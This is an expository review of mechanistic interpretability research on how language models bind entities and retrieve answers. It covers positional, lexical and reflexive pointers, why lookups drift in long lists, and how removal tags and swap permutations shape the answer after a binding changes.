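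Copying the state after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, because the state already held the payload. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions and does not occur in the second story. At those layers, the copied state held the reference "first drink", which was right for Carla in the second story but led to Bob's drink in the first. A pointer with the other character's ordering ID therefore causes a misbinding, in which the model attributes Bob's beer to Carla's cup.

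Further interventions located the other parts. The table gives the layers in which each replacement had the stated effect.

| State replaced in the first story | Layers | Answer about Carla's cup |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 34–52 | beer |
| Last token | after 56 | tea |
| Both drinks | 33–38 | beer |
| Characters and objects, drinks held fixed | 20–34 | beer |
| Characters and objects, drinks free to change | none | mostly unchanged |

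For the third row, the second story was the first with its two sentences swapped. The experimenters replaced the state at "beer" with the state at "beer" from the reordered story, where it is the second drink, and did the same for "coffee". Each word stayed in place but received the other's address and ordering ID. The pointer still pointed to second place, which now led to "beer".

The last two rows show why the reference needs two copies. When the experimenters exchanged the ordering IDs of the characters and objects but froze the states at the drinks, the pointer changed and the addresses did not, so the model retrieved the wrong drink. When they let the drinks' states update too, the address and pointer both changed and still matched. A wrong ordering ID therefore causes a misbinding only if the two copies differ in a way that makes the pointer match another word's address.

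A mismatch can also block retrieval. In another version, the story adds that one character can see the other's actions, and the model uses a third lookback to account for this. The experimenters took stories with the answer "unknown" and inserted states from stories in which the character could see. Replacing only the states in the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only the states in the question changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they replaced both. Replacing only one set probably updated one copy of the reference, so it no longer matched the other.

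Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with similar results. Qwen also used the mechanism in stories with three characters who could not see one another. On an existing set of more varied stories, the pointer and the payload appeared in about the same layers of Llama-3-70B as before but in different directions of the residual stream, so the algorithm may be more general than the vectors that carry it.

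### Different names for the same heads

The two studies are fairly consistent, though they use different terms. The answer lookback corresponds to two steps in the Llama-7B circuit. The position transmitters supply the pointer at the last token, and the value fetchers use it to retrieve the payload.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, introduced further names. They used the roles in the Llama-7B circuit as a guide but selected the heads afresh, on a task in which two boxes swap their contents. Their "answer retrievers" correspond to value fetchers, and their "dereferencers" correspond roughly to position transmitters. A dereferencer fetches the reference that the answer retrievers then use to locate and fetch the object. Unlike the position transmitters in Llama-7B, their "swap position transmitters" carry information about the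 swap.

In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to reach 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model and 34 per cent for random sets of heads. Oh and Demberg then tested the dereferencers by replacing only their attention weights at the last token. The right answer in the original text was "sock", which appeared in the second statement. When the replacement weights came from a text whose answer was in the first statement, the logit of "rabbit", the object in the original's first statement, rose by 6.79. In a control, the weights came from a text with a different right answer in the same place as "sock", and the logit of that new object rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore carry a reference to a place and hardly any information about the object itself.

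Role names like these describe what a group of heads does on average. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent analyse the heads of the Llama-7B circuit one at a time, and found that several "value fetchers" did not consistently behave that way. Still, when Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of heads, heads from the same published group were more interchangeable than heads from random groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping scored 0.17 and random groupings averaged −0.24.

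### Why attention patterns are not enough

Checking which heads attend from the question to the right attribute would be a much quicker way to find lookup heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this shortcut on three models with about a billion active parameters each. The prompts described two people living in two cities, followed by a question about where one of them lives. In each model, Xu picked the five heads whose attention from the last token was most selective for the right city, and replaced their outputs with averages.

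In Pythia 1B, Xu raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent by disabling these five heads together. Disabling any one of them alone raised it by between 13 and 23 points, while disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Four of the five were attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. They attended only secondarily to the right city, and almost as much to the wrong one. Xu's explanation is that the sinks' main output competed with the computation that finds the city.

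The intervention reduced both misbindings and other errors. Before it, Pythia ranked the right city above the wrong one in 73.2 per cent of cases, but the right city was its top answer in only 49.0 per cent. In the 24 per cent that make up the difference, the top answer was a word other than the two cities. After the intervention, accuracy was 86.4 per cent, so the right city must have outranked the wrong one in at least that share of cases, an increase of at least 13 points.

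The effect did not recur in the other two models. In OLMo 1B, all five selected heads were attention sinks, yet disabling them lowered accuracy by 26.6 points. Individually, three of the heads helped accuracy, one hurt it and one made no difference. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, disabling the selected heads lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, not much more than disabling random heads from the same layers. Disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy the most in both models, by 32.0 and 37.6 points. Xu describes Pythia's result on this task as the only clear case of a selected group that interferes with the answer.

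Filtering out the attention sinks does not make the shortcut reliable. In Pythia, the five best candidates that were not sinks supported the answer, and disabling them caused a drop of 16.2 points. In OLMo, the same filter removed the heads that mattered, and the five it left had almost no effect.

Attention weights show where a head reads but not what it writes. A head can attend to the right city and still lower that city's logit, or write something that no later layer uses. Heads that affect the answer may also attend to a different word, as the position detectors in Llama-7B do. To identify a lookup head, an experimenter therefore has to change its output and measure the effect on the answer.

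Causal tests can mislead too. If an experimenter disables one head and backup heads take over, the test underestimates the disabled head's role. When the experimenter disables a group, the effects of heads that help and heads that hurt can cancel out. Xu therefore recommends testing each selected head separately as well.

### Circuits for right answers

Researchers have mapped these circuits mainly on answers that the model gets right, so their results show where errors could occur, but not that they do. Each lookback experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model had answered correctly. Gemma2-9B made no errors on the items that Oh and Demberg used to evaluate their circuit.

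The way Prakash and colleagues selected heads in the Llama-7B study can also leave out those that cause wrong answers. They kept the routes whose disruption most reduced the probability of the correct word. Disrupting a head that pushes the model towards another box's object would raise that probability, so the procedure would leave that head out. Their pruning step likewise considered only heads that contribute positively. Llama-7B improved when it ran only Goat's circuit, which shows that heads that cause wrong answers affect its performance.

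A circuit's accuracy also does not show that it reproduces the model's mistakes. Llama-7B and its circuit both answer 66 per cent of items correctly, but this comparison uses only averages, so they could fail on different items or give different wrong objects on the same ones.

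## Why the lookup drifts to a neighbouring entity in long lists

Most experiments on tags and pointers have used lists of two to eight items. An ordering ID only has to distinguish the first item from the second in a list of two, but in a list of twenty it also has to distinguish the eleventh from the tenth and the twelfth. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this signal is sharp for the first and last items but unreliable in the middle of the list, where it spreads over several neighbours. Models can still answer questions about the middle items correctly because they also use two other signals.

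### Three kinds of pointer

The texts in this study are lists of short statements that end with a question. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. To answer it, the model needs a pointer at the last token that leads to "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by what the pointer refers to:

- The positional mechanism uses the statement's place in the list. Tim is in the fourth statement, so the model fetches the food from the fourth statement. This is the ordering ID of earlier studies.
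- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The model fetches the food from the statement that contains "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct reference to the answer word. The pointer refers to "tea" itself, and the model fetches the word at that address.

Some questions require something like the reflexive mechanism. A question about Tim can match the state at "tea" directly, because that state can contain information about the earlier word "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to fetch "Tim", but a lexical match is impossible because the state at "Tim" contains nothing about the tea, just as the state at "bell" contained nothing about Box B. The state at "tea" instead stores a reference to "Tim". The state at "tea" in the question copies this reference from the earlier "tea", and the last token then uses it to fetch "Tim".

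Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this route by blocking attention between particular words. When the answer was the first entity in its statement, accuracy fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the question's word from attending, in layers 8 to 12, to its earlier occurrence and the token after that. When the answer came later in its statement, accuracy was still 90 per cent after they blocked the question's word from attending to every entity in the list, in all layers. A lexical pointer does not need this attention, since the question already contains the word it uses.

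### One intervention, three predictions

For an ordinary question, all three pointers lead to the same word, so we cannot tell from the answer which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which the pointers lead to different words. The base text is the one above, with the question about Tim. The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

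In one experiment, researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a run on a source text into a run on a base text, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. In the source text, Ann is in the second statement and the answer is "pie". The copied state could therefore refer to the second statement, to Ann, or to "pie", and each reference leads to a different word in the base text.

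| Pointer that takes effect | What it refers to | Answer from the base text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second statement | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |
| None of the copied pointers | Tim's statement | tea |

The answer "pie" could mean that the copied state held a pointer to "pie", or that it already held the answer to the source question. To separate the two, the researchers changed the source text so that its answer was a word missing from the base text, such as "cod". A pointer to "cod" would find nothing in the base text, whereas a copied answer would still come out as "cod". Gemma-2-2B did not give the missing word when they copied the state at the chosen layer, but it did when they copied the state one layer later. Since the model can evidently name a word that the text doesn't contain, the earlier state must have held a pointer.

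When the lexical or reflexive pointer had no target, the model used the positional pointer instead, and its answers scattered around the position that pointer indicated.

### Sharp at the ends, diffuse in the middle

The main experiments used lists of 20 statements and nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians who each play a genre on an instrument. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did eight more tasks, on subjects that included laboratory experiments, sports events and Python dictionaries. Across the text pairs, each of the three pointers could refer to any position in the list.

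When the positional pointer indicated the beginning or end of the list, it determined the answer almost alone. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers. The lexical and reflexive pointers accounted for many of the others, but some answers matched none of the three predictions. These answers clustered around the statement the positional pointer indicated and became rarer with distance from it. For example, a pointer to the tenth statement could produce the item from the ninth or the twelfth.

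How much each of the other two pointers contributes depends on where the answer appears in its statement. In statements with three entities, the reflexive pointer matters most when the answer comes first, the lexical pointer matters most when it comes last, and both contribute when it is in the middle. The overall pattern appeared in all nine models and all ten tasks, and it persisted when the wording varied from one statement to the next ("was left in box", "ended up in box"). Within the Qwen family, the positional pointer was more effective in larger models.

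Longer lists contain more tokens as well as more items, and either could weaken the positional pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the list from 3 to 20 statements and found that, as it grew, the pointer lost its effect in the middle of the list. Padding the shorter texts to the length of the 20-statement one, using sentences that contained nothing to bind, changed the results only slightly. The number of items therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text, at least over this range.

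The researchers trained a linear probe to read an item's place from the hidden states. It separated the first and last items well, but the states for middle items overlapped, and the overlap increased with the length of the list. This fits the idea that the lookup drifts because similar tags are easier to confuse, though measurements disagree on where the crowding occurs. In Zhou's lists of eight facts, the pointers lay closest together towards the end, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a sharp signal. The last item has a neighbour on only one side, which may partly offset the crowding.

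Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, repeated the positional test on Gemma-2-2B with ten statements about people filling containers with drinks. They swapped the last-token states between pairs of prompts in both directions, and counted a pair as successful only if both answers matched the positional mechanism's predictions. Only 24 per cent of pairs succeeded. The prompts that worked well together mostly asked about the first three statements or the last one, while prompts about the fourth to ninth mostly failed. The sharp region therefore covered more statements at the start of the list than at the end. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this study and the original, so the replication is not fully independent.

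A related effect may occur when a text describes removing an object from a box. Tang and colleagues found that suppression of the removed object also spread to objects in nearby boxes. This spread was much weaker, if present at all, when the prompt included two worked examples.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in a formula for the logit of each candidate answer. For the candidate in statement i of a list of n, it is

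Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the statements to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer. N is the density of a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on i_P, so the positional term also raises the logits of neighbouring candidates. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for the candidate in statement i_L and 0 for all others. This is called a one-hot term, because it raises the logit of a single candidate. The weights w set the strength of each term, and those for the lexical and reflexive terms vary with the place in the list. The spread of the positional term also depends on the place:

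σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The numbers α, β and γ are fitted to the data. On the music task, when the answer was the middle entity of its statement, the fitted spread was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

An example with invented weights shows how a wide spread makes the model drift to a neighbour. Suppose there are five candidates, the third is correct, and w_pos is 10. With a spread of 0.5, the positional term gives the correct candidate a logit of 7.98 and its two neighbours 1.08 each. With a spread of 2, the logits are 1.99 and 1.76. The correct candidate loses most of its lead because the area under a normal curve is fixed, so a wider curve is also lower. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, after a softmax over the five candidates.

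| Invented setting | 1st | 2nd | 3rd (correct) | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spread 2 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 28.6 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| Spread 2, lexical weight 3 on the 3rd | 2.0 | 3.5 | 89.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

With the wide positional spread and no other signal, the model is more likely to name one of the two neighbours than the correct item. A lexical weight of 3 brings the correct item back up to 89 per cent, even though the positional term is just as diffuse. A weight of 1 would bring it to only 52 per cent.

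### How well the formula fits

To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 interventions on Gemma-2-2B for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R, which makes 8,000 combinations with 20 statements. They averaged the model's probabilities within each combination, fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the averages, and kept the rest for validation and testing. They measured fit with the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcome in common.

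The table gives the similarities for the music task, where each statement has three entities and the answer can be any of them.

| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional term one-hot, others unchanged | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
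| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One-hot positional term only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every candidate | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula scores 0.95 on average. A formula based on the earlier view, that the model reads whatever is at the right position, averages 0.44, which is worse than assigning every candidate equal probability. Removing the lexical term barely changes the score when the answer comes first in its statement, and neither does removing the reflexive term when the answer comes last, which agrees with the intervention results. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, the full formula scores between 0.92 and 0.94.

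The comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 somewhat overstates the evidence for three separate mechanisms. The one-hot version assigns no probability to neighbouring items, so it scores poorly wherever answers scatter. A Gaussian positional term alone averages about 0.76. Much of the improvement therefore comes from letting the positional signal spread, and the lexical and reflexive terms account for the rest.

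The "95% agreement" in the abstract measures the similarity between average distributions, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. The model might spread its probability over several neighbours in every text, or it might strongly favour the ninth item in one text and the eleventh in another. This difference matters for errors, but the two cases could look the same when averaged over 150 runs.

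The formula also leaves out some interactions, because it only adds the three terms. When the lexical pointer referred to a statement near the one the positional pointer referred to, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When it referred to a statement near the reflexive pointer's, the lexical effect shrank. The formula still comes close to the best fit obtained. Replacing the Gaussian with the positional logits measured in the model raised the similarity by no more than 0.02.

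### Filler text and "lost in the middle"

People seldom write twenty parallel statements in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the texts somewhat more natural by inserting filler such as "this is a known fact" between the statements, up to 500 tokens at a time. In Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task, the balance between the mechanisms stayed much the same when the text became ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence, and the positional pointer and the stray answers around it gained a little. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first statement, but was stronger in the second half.

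Models can miss information in the middle of long texts. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which places one relevant fact at a chosen point among distractors and asks the model about it. Accuracy is high when the fact is near the beginning or end and lower when it is in between. A suggested explanation is that the lexical pointer may become too weak to correct a diffuse positional pointer. In the invented example, this corresponds to lowering the lexical weight from 3 to 1.

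The match is only partial, because at the longest filler length the positional signal was weakest throughout the first half of the list, except at the first statement, rather than in the middle. The filler test also measured which pointer controlled the answer after an intervention, not how often the model was wrong. An experimenter could test the link by taking facts that a model misses in the middle of a long text, sharpening the pointer to them and checking whether the answers improve.

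Other research links the effect to training. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), it appeared in models trained from scratch on two tasks together, one requiring short-term memory and the other long-term memory, which suggests that it is an adaptation to the retrieval that training requires. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B during further training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had the most difficulty with facts 30 to 80 per cent of the way through, and the extra training substantially reduced this difficulty. The weakness is evidently not a fixed property of the model's architecture, but both findings are compatible with a diffuse pointer, since training could affect how precise the pointer is and how much the model depends on it.

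### When the pointers agree

In their conference slides *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy without interventions stays above 98 per cent as the list grows, even though the models depend less on position. Li and colleagues also used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The 20 per cent figure therefore does not mean that models get 80 per cent of questions about the middle of a list wrong.

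The difference arises because the interventions make the pointers point to different candidates. In an ordinary run they point to the same one, and a sharp lexical or reflexive pointer makes up for a diffuse positional one. In the invented example with a spread of 2, moving the lexical weight of 3 from the third candidate to the first reduces the third candidate's probability from 89 to 8 per cent and raises the first's to 75 per cent, although neither pointer has become less precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed the effect of agreement between pointers in Gemma-2-2B by making the positional pointer refer to the same statement as the lexical or the reflexive one. The model then consistently gave the item from that statement.

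The experiments therefore show how a lookup could drift, but it would actually drift only if the other pointers were also weak or wrong. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) describe a model in which the other pointers seem to be nearly absent. They trained a small transformer on descriptions of up to eight coloured shapes, each with a label, and the model had to find the label of the shape with a given colour. Its accuracy was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes but averaged only 37.2 per cent on longer ones. Using the intervention from *Mixing Mechanisms*, they found that the model relied almost entirely on position.

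They then trained the same network on pictures of the shapes, and afterwards on a mixture of pictures and text. A shape's position in a picture is unrelated to its colour or label, so counting positions doesn't help. The network switched to a mainly lexical pointer, which they call symbolic, and kept using it on text.

| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists | Main pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2 | positional |
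| Text with added noise tokens | 57.5 | positional |
| Pictures, then pictures and text | 69.5 | lexical |
| The same with noise tokens | 83.6 | lexical |

The change of pointer probably explains only part of the improvement. Noise tokens between the items raised accuracy by 20 points even though the network still relied mostly on position, apparently because they exposed it to a wider range of token positions. The errors may also differ from those in *Mixing Mechanisms*. This network had to count past the list places in its training data, whereas the pretrained models had trouble in the middle of the list but not at the end.

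Buzeta and colleagues found a weaker version of the same relation in released models. They measured the strength of the lexical pointer relative to the positional one in three generations of Qwen models and their vision-language versions. The ratio was higher in the vision-language version in every generation, at 1.50 against 1.38 in Qwen 2, 1.28 against 1.22 in Qwen 2.5 and 2.46 against 1.82 in Qwen 3. On a text-only retrieval task, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model answered 62.6 per cent of questions correctly and its vision-language version answered 76.0 per cent. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pointer, because the two versions differ in all their additional training.

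If a diffuse positional pointer causes natural errors, a model's wrong answers should often come from positions next to the correct one. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for this pattern in their lists of entities and tasks. Position in the list helped predict whether a model would fail, but the wrong answers came from a neighbouring position no more often than expected by chance, and in some cases less often.

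This is the most direct test so far on unpatched errors, and it counts against neighbour drift as their usual cause. It does not refute the full formula, because Ravulapalli and Chadha tested position without the lexical and reflexive pointers. Accuracy on their lists was also highest for early items and did not recover at the end, possibly because of the filler before the question. They do not consider the two settings directly comparable.

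Even when wrong answers come from neighbouring places, the pointer may not be at fault. In the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory, the model judges whether the current item in a sequence matches the one N places earlier. Gong (2026) tested 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on this task in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. Errors were concentrated on sequences where the current item matched one next to the correct place. When the models overlooked a true match, the relevant attention heads had usually attended to the correct item. Gong concludes that competing items interfered after the model had found the right one. The attention result doesn't cover false reports of a match with a neighbour, so an imprecise pointer could still cause some of those errors.

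## What happens to the lookup when a binding changes

In the lists discussed so far, nothing moves, so the object the text first places in a box is always the answer. Suppose the three-box text continues with "Remove the bell from Box B. Put the drum into Box B." A model could rewrite its stored bindings at this point, and the usual lookup would then return the drum. It could also leave the original bindings alone, store the two operations separately, and work out the contents of Box B when the question is asked.

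Whether the model rewrites its bindings while reading affects which errors are likely. If it does, one faulty update would corrupt the answer to every later question about that box. If it doesn't, "bell" stays bound to Box B, and the model has to select "drum" over "bell" each time it is asked about that box. Most evidence on pretrained models favours this second strategy.

### Probes for one box and for all boxes

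Tang and colleagues looked for stored states in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, using the boxes task with up to twelve operations. They recorded the residual stream at the final "the", just before the model names an object, and trained linear probes on it. Each of the 100 objects in the data set had a global probe, which predicted which of the seven boxes held that object, or that none did. The local probes predicted only whether an object was in the box the question asked about. Most objects are absent from any given text, so the scores cover only objects that the text mentions.

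In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy in every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached almost 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set of probes, which only detected whether the text had mentioned an object, was also very accurate. The final state therefore encodes which objects occur in the text and which of them are in the queried box, but it contains little information about what the other boxes hold.

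The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes work, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes. The probes found 63 per cent of the objects in the queried box, and 57 per cent of their positive answers were right. They also read the model's state at the final "the", when the contents of the other boxes are no longer needed. The absence of those contents there doesn't rule out that the model stored them earlier.

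Tang and colleagues therefore also trained probes at the box labels inside the operations, where the model could store the affected box's updated state. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29 per cent of the objects in the box, and 13 per cent of their positive answers were right. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 51 and 15 per cent. The CodeLlama probes did poorly even at the box label in the question, with 36 and 9 per cent. Probes could read the box's contents mainly at the last token.

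Tang and colleagues found that a box's old and final contents became readable in about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel. If the last token processed the operations in order, with earlier layers handling earlier operations, the old contents would be readable in earlier layers than the final contents.

If no single state holds the current situation, the evidence for it must be spread over the text. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) measured how much of this evidence is present, using simple generated stories in which people pick up, carry and drop things. A linear probe on the state of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of a sentence recovered 42.0 per cent of the objects' locations. Liu then trained a decoder that estimates where each person is and who holds each object, and carries these estimates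 from sentence to sentence. A fixed rule puts a held object where its holder is and leaves a dropped object where it was. This decoder recovered 98.1 per cent of the locations, and a version restricted to the sentences read so far recovered 97.3 per cent. The model's states thus contain nearly all the necessary evidence, but because the decoder relied on a rule that Liu supplied, its success does not show that the model combines the evidence in the same way.

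One experiment, however, suggests that a model's internal states at one change also carry some of the result of an earlier change. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave gemma-4-26b short histories in which objects change places twice. They replaced the internal states at the second swap with states from a history with a different first swap. This should have made no difference if those states described only the second swap, but the model's answers moved towards the other history in 28 to 59 per cent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 per cent after a sham edit. The effect is modest and comes from a single model. When the model could reason in writing before answering, it went back over the history and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

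### Adding an object

"Put the drum into Box B" adds a new pairing of object and box, and a model can process it much like one more statement in the opening list. Tang and colleagues traced the heads that retrieve an original object and those that retrieve an added one. In CodeLlama-13B, both circuits have four groups of heads, with roles like those in Llama-7B's lookup circuit. The two circuits share a fair number of heads in the groups that work at the last token, but few in the groups that work at the box labels. Both circuits also pass on an object's place in the text through nearly the same directions of the residual stream.

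Two groups of heads can do the same job without having many heads in common. Tang and colleagues swapped the groups between the two circuits, one at a time. Accuracy held up best when they swapped the heads that tie an object to the label in its own statement, even though the two circuits' versions of this group share hardly any heads.

After a put operation, a question about the box's contents has at least two correct objects as its answer. CodeLlama-13B's first word was one of them in about 91 per cent of cases, but the model gave the full contents in only 19 per cent. It usually listed only the original objects or only the added ones. Of the objects it named, 91 per cent belonged in the box, so most of these errors are omissions rather than misbindings.

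To find out what marks the drum as present, Tang and colleagues trained probes to sort each box-object pair into three classes: never there, there now, and removed. They then projected the directions these probes used out of the model's state and let the model answer. When they erased this "exist tag" at the box label of a put statement, in one of a few early layers, the model often left out the added object but still named the others.

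Erasing the tag at the added object itself worked less well, because the model often stopped naming the original objects too. In about 80 per cent of these errors, the model named an object one place away from the target in the order of mention. In roughly another 10 per cent, it listed objects from the start of the text, and the rest had no clear pattern. The number of objects in the answer usually stayed the same, so the model apparently tracks how many objects to name separately from which ones.

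A diffuse positional pointer would produce this drift to a neighbour. With the tag gone, the pointer still leads to roughly the right part of the list, and the model names an item from there. But the 80 per cent figure describes errors after one particular edit in one model. It is not an estimate for ordinary errors, among which Ravulapalli and Chadha found no excess of neighbours in their lists of tasks.

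### Removing an object

A removal is harder to handle in this way. The last token can still attend to the word "bell" and its address earlier in the text, so something has to stop the model from naming the bell. Tang and colleagues compared the removed object's logit with its logit in the same text without the removal. In CodeLlama-13B, adding a removal raised the logits of most objects, perhaps because the extra sentence made the task clearer. The removed object's logit rose much less than the others. This gap was smaller, but still present, when the text removed the object from a box that the question did not ask about.

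The probes detected a "removed" signal at both the object and the box label in the removal statement, with higher accuracy at the label. Only the signal at the object affected the answer. When Tang and colleagues erased it in an early layer, the model named the removed object again. Erasing the signal at the label didn't change the answer, nor did several stronger edits there. The signal that the model uses therefore marks the bell as removed without specifying the box, which Tang and colleagues call global removal.

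This shortcut is harmless in the standard boxes task. Each object occurs only once, and the text only removes objects from boxes that hold them, so a removed object is no longer in any box. A high score therefore does not show whether the tag is global or applies to a single box. The tag does not seem to come from training on code, since Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed the same suppression across boxes.

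### Three failures that the tag predicts

If the tag applies everywhere, a model should fail when the same object is absent from one box and present in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The examples below use the boxes from earlier sections.

| Case | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The apple is in Box A. The bell is in Box B. Remove the bell from Box A. What is in Box B? | bell |
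| Same object in two boxes | The bell is in Box A. The coin and the bell are in Box B. Remove the bell from Box A. What is in Box B? | coin, bell |
| Object put back | The apple is in Box A. The bell is in Box B. Remove the bell from Box B. Put the bell into Box A. What is in Box A? | apple, bell |

A failure means the model treated the bell as gone from every box. For these failures, the researchers erased the tag at the object in the removal statement and checked whether the model then named the object. Repair rates are for the single layer that worked best, and all figures are percentages.

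| Case | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Same object in two boxes | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| Object put back | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The first case is a slightly unfair test, since a reader might think the writer meant Box B and got the label wrong. The second case doesn't have this ambiguity, and erasing the tag brought the object back in about three quarters of failures in both models. This is fairly direct evidence that the tag caused those failures, because the edit changes nothing else that the probes can identify.

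In the third case, Llama-3.1-70B failed on only about three texts, too few for its repair rate to mean much. CodeLlama-13B failed often, and erasing the tag seldom helped. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to work out that the put came after the removal, which erasing the tag doesn't help with.

Omitting the bell can also lead to a misbinding, because the prompt ends with "contains the" and a model that has suppressed the only object in the box still has to name something. In the first case, only 61 per cent of the objects that CodeLlama-13B named and 63 per cent of those that Llama-3.1-70B named belonged in the box. In the other two cases, the figure was at least 85 per cent.

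The tag explains these specially designed failures better than it explains ordinary ones. After a single normal removal, CodeLlama-13B's first word was right in 84 per cent of cases, but it gave the exact contents in only 32 per cent. When it failed, it either repeated the original contents, including the removed object (an old-value error), or added objects from adjacent boxes to what was left (a misbinding). Tang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers and found that weaker suppression of the removed object did not account for the wrong ones.

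All of these rates come from prompts without worked examples. After one operation on the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents in 29 per cent of cases without examples and 91 per cent with two. Even with examples, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent after seven operations. Nobody has yet measured the three failures using prompts that include examples.

### A swap changes the pointer

A swap removes nothing from the scene, so suppression alone cannot produce the right answer. Oh and Demberg studied a text that puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, and then swaps the contents of R and S. The model should then answer "sock" when asked about Box R.

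They propose that the original binding IDs stay as they were and that the model changes only the ID it looks for. With IDs that count from 0, the rabbit and Box R have ID 0, the sock and Box S have ID 1, and the toy and Box T have ID 2. A swap between the boxes with IDs i and j then defines a permutation ρ of the IDs:

ρ(k) = j if k = i

ρ(k) = i if k = j

ρ(k) = k otherwise

For this swap, i is 0 and j is 1. A question about Box R starts with ID 0, the permutation changes that ID to 1, and the model retrieves the object that has had ID 1 since the opening list.

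| Box in the question | Its original ID | ID after ρ | Object with that ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | sock |
| S | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| T | 2 | 2 | toy |

If the model skips the permutation, it looks up ID 0 and outputs "rabbit". This is both an old-value error and a misbinding, because the rabbit used to be in Box R and is now in Box S.

Oh and Demberg first tested the proposal by copying states between runs on 300 pairs of texts. Information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" in the list to the last token, in late layers, without passing through a box label. Information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rebuilt the whole scene after the swap, the sock should have become attached to Box R before its information reached the last token.

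They also copied the state at the full stop after the swap and asked about each box in turn. This affected the answer for only one box, whereas all three answers would have changed if that state had held the complete updated scene. Copying the state at the final colon had a stronger effect and worked for all three boxes. The pattern was similar with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

### Redirecting the lookup

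Oh and Demberg's circuit in Gemma2-9B has 17 dereferencers and 11 answer retrievers. Nine other heads update the position to look for, and one head carries information about the swap. The circuit usually picks the right object, but its average margin over the other candidates is 2.76 logits, compared with 8.87 in the whole model. Circuits in three other models also recovered most of the accuracy.

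| Model | Heads in circuit | Whole model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
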